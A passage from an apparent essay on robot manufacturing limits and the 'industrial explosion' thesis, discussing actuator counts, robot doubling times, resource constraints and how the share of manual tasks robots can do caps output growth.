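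Manufacturers also face a trade-off between the number of robots they build and the quality of the hands. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators, or motorised joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and production would hit its limit sooner. Denain and Rivière don't consider this a serious obstacle for warehouses or light manufacturing, since simple grippers are often good enough. It could matter more for robots doing the work of electricians and mechanics.

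### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots. These are central to *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the first stage of the explosion, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive, so output rises before robots are dexterous. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots, factories and power supplies. Forethought thinks this system could double in size about once a year with physical technology like today's. Much smaller machines might eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

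If a million robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. World production of robot arms currently takes about eight years to double. Production of tanks and fighter planes grew faster in wartime, and from such examples Denain and Rivière estimate that the output of established kinds of robots could double every 10 to 16 months after a large jump in demand. Forethought's one-year doubling is within that range.

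The comparison makes an industrial explosion look easier than it would be, though. Wartime governments expanded tank production by taking steel, factories and workers from the rest of the economy. An industrial explosion would have to expand steel production and factories too, so it could not rely on diverting them from elsewhere. It would also have to keep growing at that pace through many doublings, whereas tank production fell sharply as soon as the demand ended.

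Readers of the essay have questioned whether there would be enough resources. Forethought guesses there would be, because shortages have never capped economic growth; people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or mined more. One reader replies that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where population grew until food ran short. Another accepts that current solar technology limits growth but argues that better technology could exceed that limit, citing duckweed, a tiny plant that multiplies very fast. Past growth is weak evidence in any case, because mining companies had decades to open new mines when growth was a few percent a year and would have only months with yearly doublings.

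### Why the range of tasks matters more than speed

The second stage of the industrial explosion also assumes that robots can do essentially all the manual work. Suppose instead that they can do a share s of it, and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited robots, output can grow only until every worker is busy with the tasks the robots can't do. If the tasks are needed in fixed proportions and the number of workers stays the same, the most that output can grow is

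1 ÷ (1 − s) times

| Share of manual work robots can do | Maximum growth in output | Time to reach it, doubling once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1 year |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 6.6 years |

If the robots worked at half the speed, output would take two years to double instead of one, and it would reach the same limits in twice the time. A factory can make up for slow robots by buying more of them or running them all night, but neither makes up for a missing skill, because a thousand robots that can only fold towels can't repair a pump.

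The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers can redesign the work to avoid needing the missing skill, as they did with towel folders that use belts and air jets. A factory designed for robots from the start might need little dexterity in normal operation. Repairs are harder to redesign because things break in unexpected ways. Some tasks, such as catching a falling part, also require fast reactions, and adding more slow robots doesn't make up for the lack of speed.

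The last few percent matter even more for whether AI could do without people altogether. A power station might need 1,000 different kinds of repair, each about once a year. If robots could do 990 of them, the station would still need a human about every five weeks. If the robots became ten times as fast but learned no new repairs, it would need a human just as often.

A faster towel folder is weak evidence that AI is becoming independent of human labour. A single robot that could fold the towels, fix the dryer and rewire the laundry room would be stronger evidence, even if it took all day.
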